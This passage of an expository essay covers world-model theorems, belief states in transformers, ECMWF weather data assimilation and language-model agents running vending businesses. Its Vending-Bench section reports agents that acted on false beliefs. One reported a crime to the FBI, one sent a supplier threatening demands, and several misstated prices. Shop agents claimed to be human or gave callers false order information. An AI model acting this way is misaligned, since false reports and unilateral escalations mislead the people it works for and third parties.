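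The result is the same for every reward function that distinguishes between states, and it hardly depends on the horizon. It holds even for a single step if the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with the result for one-step goals, because the 46 bits are about how actions compare. With two actions, learning that turning left is better rules out half the possible worlds, but the chance that turning left succeeds could still be anything from 0 to 1.

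An agent can therefore be perfect at one goal while carrying very little information about its world. Ten optimal policies for ten reward functions can carry at most about 464 bits, and fewer if the policies have much in common. The agent in the world-model theorem must carry much more information because it handles an enormous number of goals, many of which depend on exact probabilities.

The 46-bit figure also depends on what the observer knew beforehand. Someone who already knew that walking forward usually moves a robot forward would learn a different amount from watching it. Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent is exactly optimal, sees the whole state, has no memory and never acts at random.

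### Agents that act at random or can't see the state

Richens and colleagues assume that their agent doesn't randomize. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that a randomizing agent must also contain a model if its failure rate is below one half. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of zero, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.07 at depth 201. The method stops working at a failure rate of one half because an agent could then choose between the two options by tossing a coin. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing about the probability.

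Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "the door opens exactly 15 times in 25 pushes" is 3,268,760 sequential goals joined by "or", one for each possible order of openings and failures. The simpler method compares two sequences, such as the door opening twice in a row and the door sticking once. The agent should choose the two openings if p² is greater than 1 − p, so we can tell from its choice whether p is above or below about 0.618. Comparing longer runs narrows the range further. With these goals, the error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, while the general bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks with 1/√n.

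More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomizing agents still holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to it. Such an agent doesn't have to keep track of where it is.

The goals refer to the true state, so only someone who sees that state can judge whether the agent has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the agent can achieve such a goal without realizing it. The goals also have no time limit, so the robot can wander at random after its first turn. It will eventually push the door 25 times, and its wandering doesn't affect how often the door opens. It needs to know the probability only when it chooses which way to turn.

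The result might fail if the agent had to hurry. It can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same to the agent, it can do as well as possible on such goals without knowing anything about the dynamics. Cifuentes's theorem is therefore about how hidden states change, and it doesn't show that the agent has any belief about which state the world is in now.

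In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent that sees only part of the state needs something like a belief state to perform well on average across a mixture of tasks. Nayebi treats predictions as bets between two outcomes. An agent that confuses situations with very different odds will lose some bets that it should have won, so an agent that does well on average can't confuse many of them. For example, an agent listening for a moving tiger would sometimes choose the wrong bet if it remembered only how many sounds came from each side, and not their order.

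*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that can learn only from its own history. Whatever it knows about how its world works must then be in its memory of that history, so the paper examines what the memory has to contain rather than what can be inferred from the agent's choices.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains a world model, but they acknowledge that the agent may not use it to plan. An agent could in principle store a separate response for every goal. An observer could calculate the transition probabilities from those responses, but the agent might have no way to apply them to a new kind of goal. The theorem therefore doesn't require the explicit, central model that Brooks kept out of his robots.

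**Whether ordinary competence is enough.** Few useful tasks resemble the goal of pushing a door 25 times and having it open at most 15 times. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural, and one could object that such goals simply test the agent's knowledge of probabilities. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of fairly simple goals, and that many other sets would probably work too. Their argument is convincing for agents that must compare long and uncertain plans, but weaker for agents that do many different tasks in which one action is obviously best.

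**How the agent gets its knowledge.** The robot must choose its first turn before it has pushed the door, so it must already know the probability. It may have learned it in training, or an engineer may have supplied it. If the robot could practice first, it could start without knowing the probability and learn it then. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will need to do some learning during the task wherever they can't learn an accurate model beforehand. Such agents have a reason to seek information, but the robot doesn't need to look for a probability it already knows.

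A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has a transition table with more than 10¹⁸ entries for every action. No real agent could meet the theorem's standard for every goal in a world this large. The theorem can still apply to a coarser description, such as whether a door is open, if that description is enough to predict what will happen next.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a model of cause and effect. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on together. A robot can plan around them without knowing whether one triggers the other. But to predict whether the alarm will still sound after someone disconnects the light, the robot has to know whether the light triggers the alarm.

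### What a model can leave out

Zhu points out that a model needs to capture only the features of the world that matter for its purpose. A courier's model of her route, for example, can leave out the colors of parked cars.

In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this idea precise with the *value equivalence principle*. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same results whenever the agent uses them to calculate how good its options are. Suppose an action can lead to three places, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are each worth 10 points and the third is worth nothing, so the action is worth 8 points. A model with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 is badly wrong about how likely the first two places are, but it also gives 8 points.

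The mistake matters when the agent's goal changes. If only the first place is worth 10 points, the action is worth 5, but the inaccurate model gives a value of 1. Grimm and colleagues showed that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the range of policies and value functions grows, until only the true model is left. This agrees with the world-model theorem, since in both cases a wider range of goals requires a more accurate model.

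DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, used an incomplete model of this kind. DeepMind trained the model to predict rewards, good moves and the value of positions, but not to reproduce the board or the screen.

For a single decision, a more accurate model can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a courier will arrive on time with probability 0.60 if she takes the bridge and 0.55 if she takes the ferry. One model gives 0.90 for the bridge and 0.20 for the ferry. Both numbers are far off, but a courier who uses this model will correctly choose the bridge. A second model gives 0.57 and 0.58. Each number is off by only 0.03, but a courier who uses this model will choose the ferry. Nathan Lambert and colleagues reported a related problem in 2020. In simulated control tasks, models that predicted the next step better did not always lead to better control. An agent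 with limited data or memory may do better to improve the predictions that affect its choices than to reduce its average error.

### Agents smaller than their world

Richens and colleagues place no limit on the agent's memory. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) propose the *big world hypothesis*, which says that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy and has to approximate it. They expect this to remain true as computers improve, partly because other agents in the world will also become more complex.

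An agent too small for its world may do better to keep learning than to settle on one policy, even if the world's rules never change. Suppose a courier alternates between two towns, spending 30 days in each, and can remember the streets of only one. If she permanently remembers one town, she knows her way around half the time. If she instead relearns the streets at each move, and this takes three days, she knows her way around 90% of the time. With a larger memory, she could learn both towns and stop relearning them. The smaller an agent's memory is, the longer it may have to keep relearning what it once knew.

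Alex Lewandowski and colleagues developed the idea further in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025). They treat the agent as a program running inside a larger computer that also runs its environment, so the agent is limited whatever its capacity. They measure how well it can continue to adapt by learning new predictions. In their tests, standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler deep linear networks did better as their capacity grew.

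Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant had examined the philosophical side of this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2018). An agent that is part of the world can't hold a complete, exact picture of it. A memory of N bits can be in 2ᴺ states. The world contains that memory and at least one more bit, so it can be in at least 2ᴺ⁺¹ states, and at least two of those must correspond to the same state of the agent's memory. In practice, almost everything in the world is outside the agent, so the agent has to ignore nearly all the differences between states of the world.

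### Belief states inside trained networks

The theorems let us infer what an agent contains from how it behaves. Other researchers have looked for world models directly, by examining the internal activity of neural networks. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position.

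Richens and colleagues have two reservations about studies of this kind. First, researchers usually train a second program, called a probe, to find the information, and it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe. Second, a board position is a state, so finding it does not show that the network has learned the dynamics.

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues tested for something closer to a full belief state. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict sequences of symbols generated by a simple process with three hidden states. The networks were given only the symbols. An ideal observer would update its belief state after every symbol, as the tiger agent does after every sound. Each belief here consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the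 possible beliefs form a fractal pattern.

A linear probe recovered the same pattern from the network's internal activity. Such a probe can stretch and rotate the activity but can't perform complicated calculations, so it is less likely to have supplied the structure itself. In another process, some beliefs gave the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network still represented these beliefs differently, so it was storing more than it needed to predict the next symbol.

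In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues studied how a transformer calculates these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all the earlier symbols at once. The researchers found that attention performs an approximate, parallel version of the update, and they could predict the resulting patterns inside the network.

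In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai and colleagues examined networks whose data came from several hidden processes at once. For five processes with three states each, a complete belief state takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take 10. When the processes were independent, the networks stored a separate belief about each one. Early in training, they also favored separate beliefs when the processes were not independent, even though this lost some accuracy.

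These networks only had to predict, and the processes were simple enough for researchers to calculate the correct beliefs. Nobody can make the same comparison for a large language model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows the full process that produced the text.

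## What a running estimate of the atmosphere costs: weather forecasting

Physicists know the laws of the atmosphere well, but nobody can calculate the correct belief about its present state, because that state is enormous and instruments measure only part of it. Forecasters instead keep a running estimate and correct it at least twice a day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has 35 member and cooperating states, publishes unusually complete figures on the resources this requires.

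ECMWF estimates the state of the atmosphere for others to act on. It passes its forecasts to national weather services and to commercial customers in more than 50 countries, whose goals range from flood warnings to energy trading, so it can't leave out much of the state just because one goal doesn't need it. ECMWF reports that its member and cooperating states contributed £62.5 million toward this work in 2023.

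### Forecast, compare, correct, repeat

Meteorologists call the method *data assimilation*, and a training course by Bonavita (2013) describes its cycle. A computer makes a short forecast from the last estimate, compares it with new observations, and combines the two into a corrected state called the *analysis*. The next short forecast starts from that analysis. The forecast contributes a great deal to the analysis because it carries forward information from earlier observations, including information about places that no instrument is measuring now.

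Suppose the forecast for a town is 20 degrees, with an error variance (the average squared error) of 4. A thermometer there reads 23 degrees, with a variance of 1. If the two errors are independent, the best weight for the reading is the forecast's share of the total variance:

weight = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

estimate = 20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4

variance of the estimate = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

This is Bayes' rule for errors with bell-shaped distributions. The estimate is more reliable than the thermometer alone, even though the forecast was much less reliable.

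Like the tiger agent, the center has to know how reliable its sources are. If the thermometer's variance were really 25, the same weight would give the estimate a variance of 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 25 = 16.16, about four times the forecast's variance.

Suppose that errors grow between readings, so that the variance is five times as large when the next one arrives. (Real errors grow more slowly.) The variance rises from 0.8 to 4, a new reading brings it back to 0.8, and this repeats for as long as the center operates. If the thermometer broke, the variance would rise to 4, 20 and 100, until the forecast was no better than a guess from the time of year. The center has to keep taking readings because the atmosphere, like the balanced stick, is unstable. If errors didn't grow, each reading would reduce the variance further, and the center could eventually stop.

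### From one temperature to a billion variables

ECMWF estimates on the order of a billion variables from far fewer observations, so each observation has to correct many variables at once. Suppose a second town has no thermometer. Its forecast is also 20 degrees with a variance of 4, and the forecast errors in the two towns tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 3. The reading in the first town then raises the estimate in the second by 3/(4 + 1) × 3 = 1.8 degrees, to 21.8, and lowers its variance from 4 to 2.2.

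To do this everywhere, the center would need a covariance for every pair of variables. A billion variables form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which would take up 4 exabytes at 8 bytes each. That is nearly three times everything ECMWF stores, so the center approximates its uncertainty about the atmosphere instead of storing it in full.

Part of the approximation is sampling. ECMWF runs several copies of the assimilation with random changes to the observations and the model, then uses the spread among the copies to estimate how wrong the forecast is likely to be, and where. It previously relied on long-term averages, which could be badly wrong in a developing storm. In a history of its data assimilation, ECMWF calls these copies the most demanding part of the system. The center therefore uses more computing to estimate its uncertainty than to produce its single best estimate. A simplified version of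 the copies needed about 30% less computing and performed better.

Observations also arrive at different times. Since 1997 ECMWF has used a method called *4D-Var*, which looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits everything observed over a period of several hours. It minimizes a total penalty:

penalty = (x − forecast)² / forecast variance + Σ (observation − what the model predicts from x)² / observation variance

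With one temperature and one reading, the penalty is (x − 20)²/4 + (x − 23)²/1, which is smallest at 22.4, as before. In the full system, a reading taken at nine o'clock can correct the estimate for six o'clock, because the model links the two. Satellites measure radiation, so the computer calculates what radiation the satellite would have measured if the forecast were right, and compares that with the actual measurement.

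Finding the minimum requires running the model forward and a related calculation backward many times. ECMWF keeps the computation manageable by doing most of the search with a simplified, coarser model and periodically checking the result with the full one.

### What ECMWF collects, computes and stores

The current figures come mostly from ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The time for each analysis comes from an account of a 2019 upgrade.

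| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Observations received | 800 million a day |
| Observations used | 60 million a day |
| Variables estimated | About a billion |
| Computing power | About 30 million billion calculations per second |
| Time for the urgent analysis | About an hour |
| Data stored | 1.4 exabytes |
| Data added | 600 terabytes a day |

ECMWF uses only about one observation in thirteen. Some fail quality checks, and ECMWF can't yet simulate others well enough to compare them with the forecast, especially satellite readings over difficult surfaces. It also thins out dense readings, because neighboring ones can share the same error, like the tiger agent's echoes, and the extra ones may add little. In one November 2024 example, it kept one in eight averaged readings from a microwave instrument, leaving about 100 kilometers between them.

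Most of the observations come from about 90 satellite instruments. Measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys remain essential because they reveal biases in the satellite data, as ECMWF's *From space to forecast* explains.

New observations don't always improve a forecast. *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations* (2026) notes that the standard test is to run the whole cycle of assimilation and forecasting with and without them. This measures the value of the information directly, but it takes a great deal of computation. ECMWF also uses a less computationally demanding method that traces a forecast's error back to individual observations and estimates whether each one made the error larger or smaller.

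The number of variables has grown faster than the number of observations. Isaksen (2013), in *Data assimilation at ECMWF*, reported that 11 to 13 million observations corrected 80 million variables twice a day, or about one observation for every seven variables. There are now 30 million observations per half day for a billion variables, or about one for every 33. Because ECMWF now tries to describe the atmosphere in much more detail, it depends more heavily on the model to fill the gaps between observations.

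Only a quarter of the supercomputer's capacity goes to operational forecasts, while another quarter goes to member states and half to research, much of which improves the model and the assimilation. ECMWF's overview of its work does not give separate figures, within the operational quarter, for estimating the present state of the atmosphere and predicting its future.

### Working against the clock

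When ECMWF began in 1975, it rented time on a computer that would have needed 12 days to produce a 10-day forecast. Three years later, its own machine took five hours, according to Hawkins (2025), in *Past, present, and future of HPC at ECMWF*. A prediction is useless if it arrives after the event, so the amount of compute an agent has can determine whether it knows anything useful about the future.

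Users expect forecasts at fixed hours, so waiting longer for late observations leaves less time for calculation. *Continuous data assimilation for the IFS*, by Lean, Bonavita and colleagues, describes how ECMWF used to handle this. For its midnight analysis, it collected observations made between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m., waited until 4 a.m. for late ones to arrive, and then calculated for about an hour. When the analysis was ready, its newest observations were about two hours old.

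Their remedy was to begin the search for the best starting state earlier and add new observations between its rounds, which take about 15 minutes each. The new schedule also left time for a fourth round. In a six-month trial, it used about 14% more observations, some of them made an hour and a half later than the old schedule allowed. Forecasts stayed accurate for two to three hours longer.

ECMWF also runs a second analysis that waits four hours for late data. This analysis comes too late for the urgent forecast, but it provides a better starting point for the next cycle because some of what the late data show about the atmosphere is still relevant half a day later.

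### How far ahead a better estimate reaches

Small errors in the analysis grow. In the simplest model, they double every T days, so an initial error e₀ becomes

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

after t days. If the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E, it is useful for

L = T × log₂(E / e₀) days.

Halving e₀ doubles E/e₀, which raises the logarithm by one and L by T. If errors double every day and a half, a center gains a day and a half of useful forecasts each time it halves the error in its analysis. Going from 10 useful days to 30 would take an analysis about 10,000 times as accurate.

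*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that forecast errors double in about 1.5 to 2.3 days in machine-learned weather models, similar to older estimates from physics-based ones. A constant doubling time is only a rough approximation, since growth slows as the error approaches the typical difference between the weather on two unrelated days.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, although the formula alone implies that a good enough analysis could extend them indefinitely. In some flows, errors on small scales double faster than errors on large ones, then spread to larger scales. A more accurate analysis leaves only errors on smaller scales, which grow faster, so each improvement adds less time. If the first halving of the error added 1.5 days to the forecast, and each later halving added 80%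 as much as the one before, infinitely many halvings would add a total of 7.5 days.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this with ECMWF's model in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They ran groups of ten forecasts from six dates, first with realistic differences between the starting states and then with differences a tenth as large. They estimated that forecasts of individual weather systems outside the tropics are useful for about 10 days. Cutting the starting errors to a tenth extended this by up to 5 days, which matches the formula's result for a doubling time of 1.5 days.

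One of their dates preceded a severe cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. Fifteen days ahead, the standard forecast did not predict it. A second forecast started from a state that differed from the first by a tenth of the current uncertainty. It predicted slightly warm weather in Europe and extreme cold in the United States. But these experiments assume a perfect model, so they measure how fast the model's own forecasts diverge, and the real atmosphere could have a different limit.

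Progress has been slow, which is consistent with the formula. ECMWF tracks how many days ahead its forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stay above a set level of accuracy. This rose from 5 days in 2002 to 6.3 in 2022, or 0.65 days per decade. When ECMWF applied one fixed forecasting system to each year's observations, the forecasts improved by only 0.2 days per decade. Better observations therefore account for roughly a third of the gain, and better models and assimilation for the rest.

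### Could the limit be 30 days?

Other estimates are longer. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite experiments with detailed physical models in which errors leveled off after 17 days in the midlatitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. They also cite an estimate of about 23 days for averages over many forecasts.

The researchers used GraphCast, a machine-learned model from Google DeepMind, to forecast the weather from 732 starting times in 2020. They then adjusted each starting state so that the forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable until day 33.

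No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it is predicting. The experiment tests whether a starting state exists that leads to a good long forecast. The adjusted states contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they were fitted to, so they can't simply have stored that weather.

The adjusted starting states may have corrected for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had. An agent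 whose prediction fails may have been wrong about the state or about the dynamics, and correcting either one can improve the prediction.

They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, so a second model can help distinguish the two kinds of error.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested four recent machine-learned models and found that they miss the rapid early growth of very small errors, the process Lorenz thought would limit forecasts. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists have believed, in which case the models' omission would hardly matter. That is possible, but there is still more evidence for a limit of about two weeks than for one of a month.

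### What machine learning has made cheaper

A physics-based model calculates how air, heat and moisture move, using millions of small steps in space and time. A machine-learned model learns from past weather how one state tends to lead to the next. GraphCast takes two states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second, then uses its own output to predict further ahead. Training takes a lot of computing, but the developers do it once, and each forecast afterward takes little.

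In February 2025 ECMWF began running AIFS, its own model of this kind, in regular service, and in July it added a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time. ECMWF reports that AIFS can make a forecast with up to 1,000 times less energy than the physics-based system. For most measures, its medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based system's. Some of the energy saving probably comes from its coarser grid. Grid points are 31 kilometers apart in the 51-forecast version and 9 kilometers apart in its physics-based counterpart, which therefore has about 12 times as many points on each level. ECMWF still considers the physics-based system indispensable for fine detail.

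The saving applies to prediction, but both systems also need data assimilation to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, as Dance (2025) points out. Suppose a center spent half its operational computing on estimating the present and half on predicting the future. Cutting the computing used for prediction by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the total by just under 50%, and further cuts to prediction could save little more.

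Even the learned dynamics depend on earlier assimilation. ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5, a record of past weather it made by running a single assimilation system over decades of observations. Much of the work that lets the new forecasts use so little computation therefore took place before training.

Some newer systems try to skip conventional assimilation and work directly from observations. *Huracan* (2025) describes one that turns observations into an estimate in a single model step, which is orders of magnitude faster than ECMWF's method. Its average forecasts mostly show the same large-scale patterns as ECMWF's. But its developers trained it to reproduce ERA5, so it inherits some of the older method's biases and also benefits from the computing used to produce ERA5.

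Systems that don't rely on a physical model at all are a better test of whether forecasters can do without assimilation. Engineers at ECMWF have built one, GraphDOP, which learns only from observations and produces skillful forecasts up to five days ahead. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that another, ObsCast, beat ECMWF's detailed physics-based forecast at European weather stations for roughly the first five hours. That is useful for warnings a few hours ahead, but far from enough to replace a ten-day forecast.

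Observation-only systems also differ in which observations they can use. GraphDOP uses several kinds of satellite measurement, while the system in *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026) accepts only direct measurements of quantities such as temperature. It therefore can't use raw satellite measurements of radiation, which conventional assimilation took decades to use well.

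### Which costs have fallen

Of the needs for data, compute and memory, only the need for compute has clearly become easier to meet, mainly for prediction, and even there the saving is per forecast. By Hawkins's figures, the number of calculations ECMWF could perform per unit of energy rose about five millionfold between 1978 and 2025, yet its computers drew 32 times as much power by the end of that period. The center used more efficient computing to make more forecasts, and more detailed ones. It may do the same with machine learning, since it plans to install its next supercomputer in 2027, with part of it designed for training machine-learning models.

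The resources needed to gather data have not fallen in the same way. A learned model still needs observations of the current atmosphere from satellites, balloons and weather stations, and ECMWF added several new satellite sources in 2025. Moving data also takes about ten times as much energy as calculating with it, according to a 2020 ECMWF technical memo.

Storage has grown most visibly, from 500 gigabytes in 1978 to well over an exabyte. The present state, with a billion variables, takes up only about 8 gigabytes. The rest includes old observations, forecasts and reconstructions of past weather, most of which an agent could discard if it already knew the dynamics perfectly. ECMWF is still learning the dynamics, and trained AIFS on weather going back to 1979.

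## Keeping track of a business over months: language-model agents in Vending-Bench

ECMWF's software compares its estimate of the atmosphere with new observations on a fixed schedule. A language-model agent has no such schedule unless someone programs one. It keeps most of its estimate of the world's state as text, and it has to choose when to check that text against the world. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well such agents keep track of a small business over months. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents.

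### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders from them by email, and waits a few days for the goods to reach its storeroom. It can check its money and the storeroom at any time. A second program, the *sub-agent*, stands in for a person on site and can fill the machine, set prices, collect cash and count the items left in the machine. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by between 5 minutes and 5 hours. Every morning the agent receives a list of what customers bought and a notice of any new email.

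The agent can check some of the state, such as the number of cans in the storeroom, whenever it wants, but it can't see the rules that determine demand. For each product, the language model GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month and the weather. The agent can learn these rules only from its own sales.

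Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once, and in most of the experiments the agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To keep track of anything older, it has a scratchpad, a store of labeled entries, and a database that it can search by meaning. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, or 12,500 per message, so most of them are presumably the same recent history, processed again at every step.

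The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes its cash, the cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price. A run ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

### A delivery that had not arrived

Backlund and Petersson ran most of their nine models five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, and o3-mini came second with $907. One person who did the same task for five hours finished with $844. But results varied widely between runs of the same model. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476.

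Many of the bad runs began when the agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. After each order, the supplier emailed an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent told the sub-agent to fill the machine, as though the goods were already in the storeroom. But deliveries could come later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent could have fixed the problem by waiting a few hours and checking the storeroom again, but it looked for some other cause instead.

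A rough calculation shows how much the error message should have changed the agent's belief. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the goods have arrived. Filling the machine fails 2% of the time when the goods are there, and always when they aren't. After one failure, the probability that they haven't arrived is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.85.

Checking the storeroom took few resources, so by Good's theorem it was worth doing whenever the answer might change the next action. But these agents had come to treat the delivery as certain, and an agent that is certain of a fact has no reason to check it.

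One false belief often led to others. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also misread the rule for ending the game. It acted as though the run would end after ten days without sales, rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a crime to the FBI. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before the goods came. It then sent the supplier a demand every day, and eventually gave him one second to pay. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent stopped working for hundreds of messages but recovered after it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to fill the machine.

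### Whether the agents ran out of memory

Backlund and Petersson tested whether forgetting might explain these failures by giving agents running on GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse, and they used their notes about as often as the others. With five runs per setting and large differences between runs, the ranking could be due to chance, but the test gives no sign that a larger window would have helped.

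The Vending-Bench paper also compares the day each model stopped making sales with the day its context window filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, 51 days after its window filled. Haiku's stopped on day 8, which was 24 days before its window filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167, and the paper concludes that memory limits do not seem to explain the breakdowns.

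Haiku's result supports part of this conclusion, since an agent can evidently fail while its whole history is still in its context window. The correlation is much weaker evidence because it rests on nine averages. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 and whose window filled on day 111, raises the correlation to 0.81. A full window could also cause failure long after it fills, when the program drops a message that the agent still needs.

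### Results in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year and scores agents only by their final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a short summary of the benchmark, the context limit is 69,000 tokens, and the program trims older text.

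GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score of $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times Gemini's score.

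The long breakdowns seem to have become much rarer, at least among the best models. In the first version, every model used its tools far less after about day 120. Andon Labs reports that the top models now use them at a steady rate all year, with no decline in performance.

Smaller errors about the state of the business are still common. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that "models misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price in an email as a lie only if the true price was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the price up. Bank balances and tool use don't measure how often an agent is wrong about its prices or stock, so it is hard to tell how much these errors have declined.

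*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that puts each agent in charge of 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and a catalog of 1,372 products for 180 simulated days. Demand is based on the sales records of real machines. Orders take three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, tracks its stock and outstanding orders, and restocks every week.

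The program turned 40,000 yuan into about 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol did better, with an average of 309,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, less than the program, whose main advantages were probably exact records and a fixed routine for updating them. Every run made money, so none of the agents collapsed like those of 2025. Each model had only three runs, all in the same simulated world.

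In one run, an agent on Kimi K3 had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total. It tried to send products to seven sites, and all 49 requests failed because the warehouse was short of those particular products. In another Kimi run, the agent ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in five weeks. The last order included 80 units of a product that hadn't sold in that time, though the warehouse already held 2,158 of them. In both runs, the agent could have looked up the number it needed. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common such errors are.

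### Agents in charge of real shops

Andon Labs has also tried agents outside simulation, starting with Claudius, which ran a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that Claudius lost money at first and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. A second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that it introduced a newer model and new instructions, tools and roles all at once, so nobody can tell which helped.

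In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) adds that Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles and told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the shop sells no tea.

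The shop lost about $13,000 in its early weeks, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site relaying Bloomberg. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a visitor's report that the shop had no customers and was still losing money fast. We can't blame all of this on poor tracking of the state, since the rent alone is $7,500 a month and the agent may have chosen products that few people want. Another agent, Mona, took over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that business boomed there in the first two weeks, though curiosity could explain much of that.

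Checking stock also costs more in a real shop. In Vending-Bench, the agent can read the exact contents of its storeroom from a database. Luna has to ask the staff, sometimes for photographs of the shop. The staff earn $22 to $24 an hour, so a ten-minute stock count costs about $4 in wages.

### Where an agent keeps its knowledge

A language-model agent can draw on four sources of knowledge, which differ in what they cost and how quickly they go out of date.

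| Source | What it provides for a vending business | Main cost | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | How shops, suppliers and prices usually work | Training, which the developer pays for once | They stay fixed after training while the world changes |
| Context window | Recent messages and tool results | Memory and compute for every token | Each entry describes the moment it arrived, and old entries drop out |
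| Notes and databases | Suppliers' addresses, agreed prices, past sales | Almost nothing to store, but tokens to write, search and reread | They stay as written until the agent changes them |
| Fresh queries | Present stock, cash and orders | A tool call, waiting time or wages | The answer is current on arrival, then ages |

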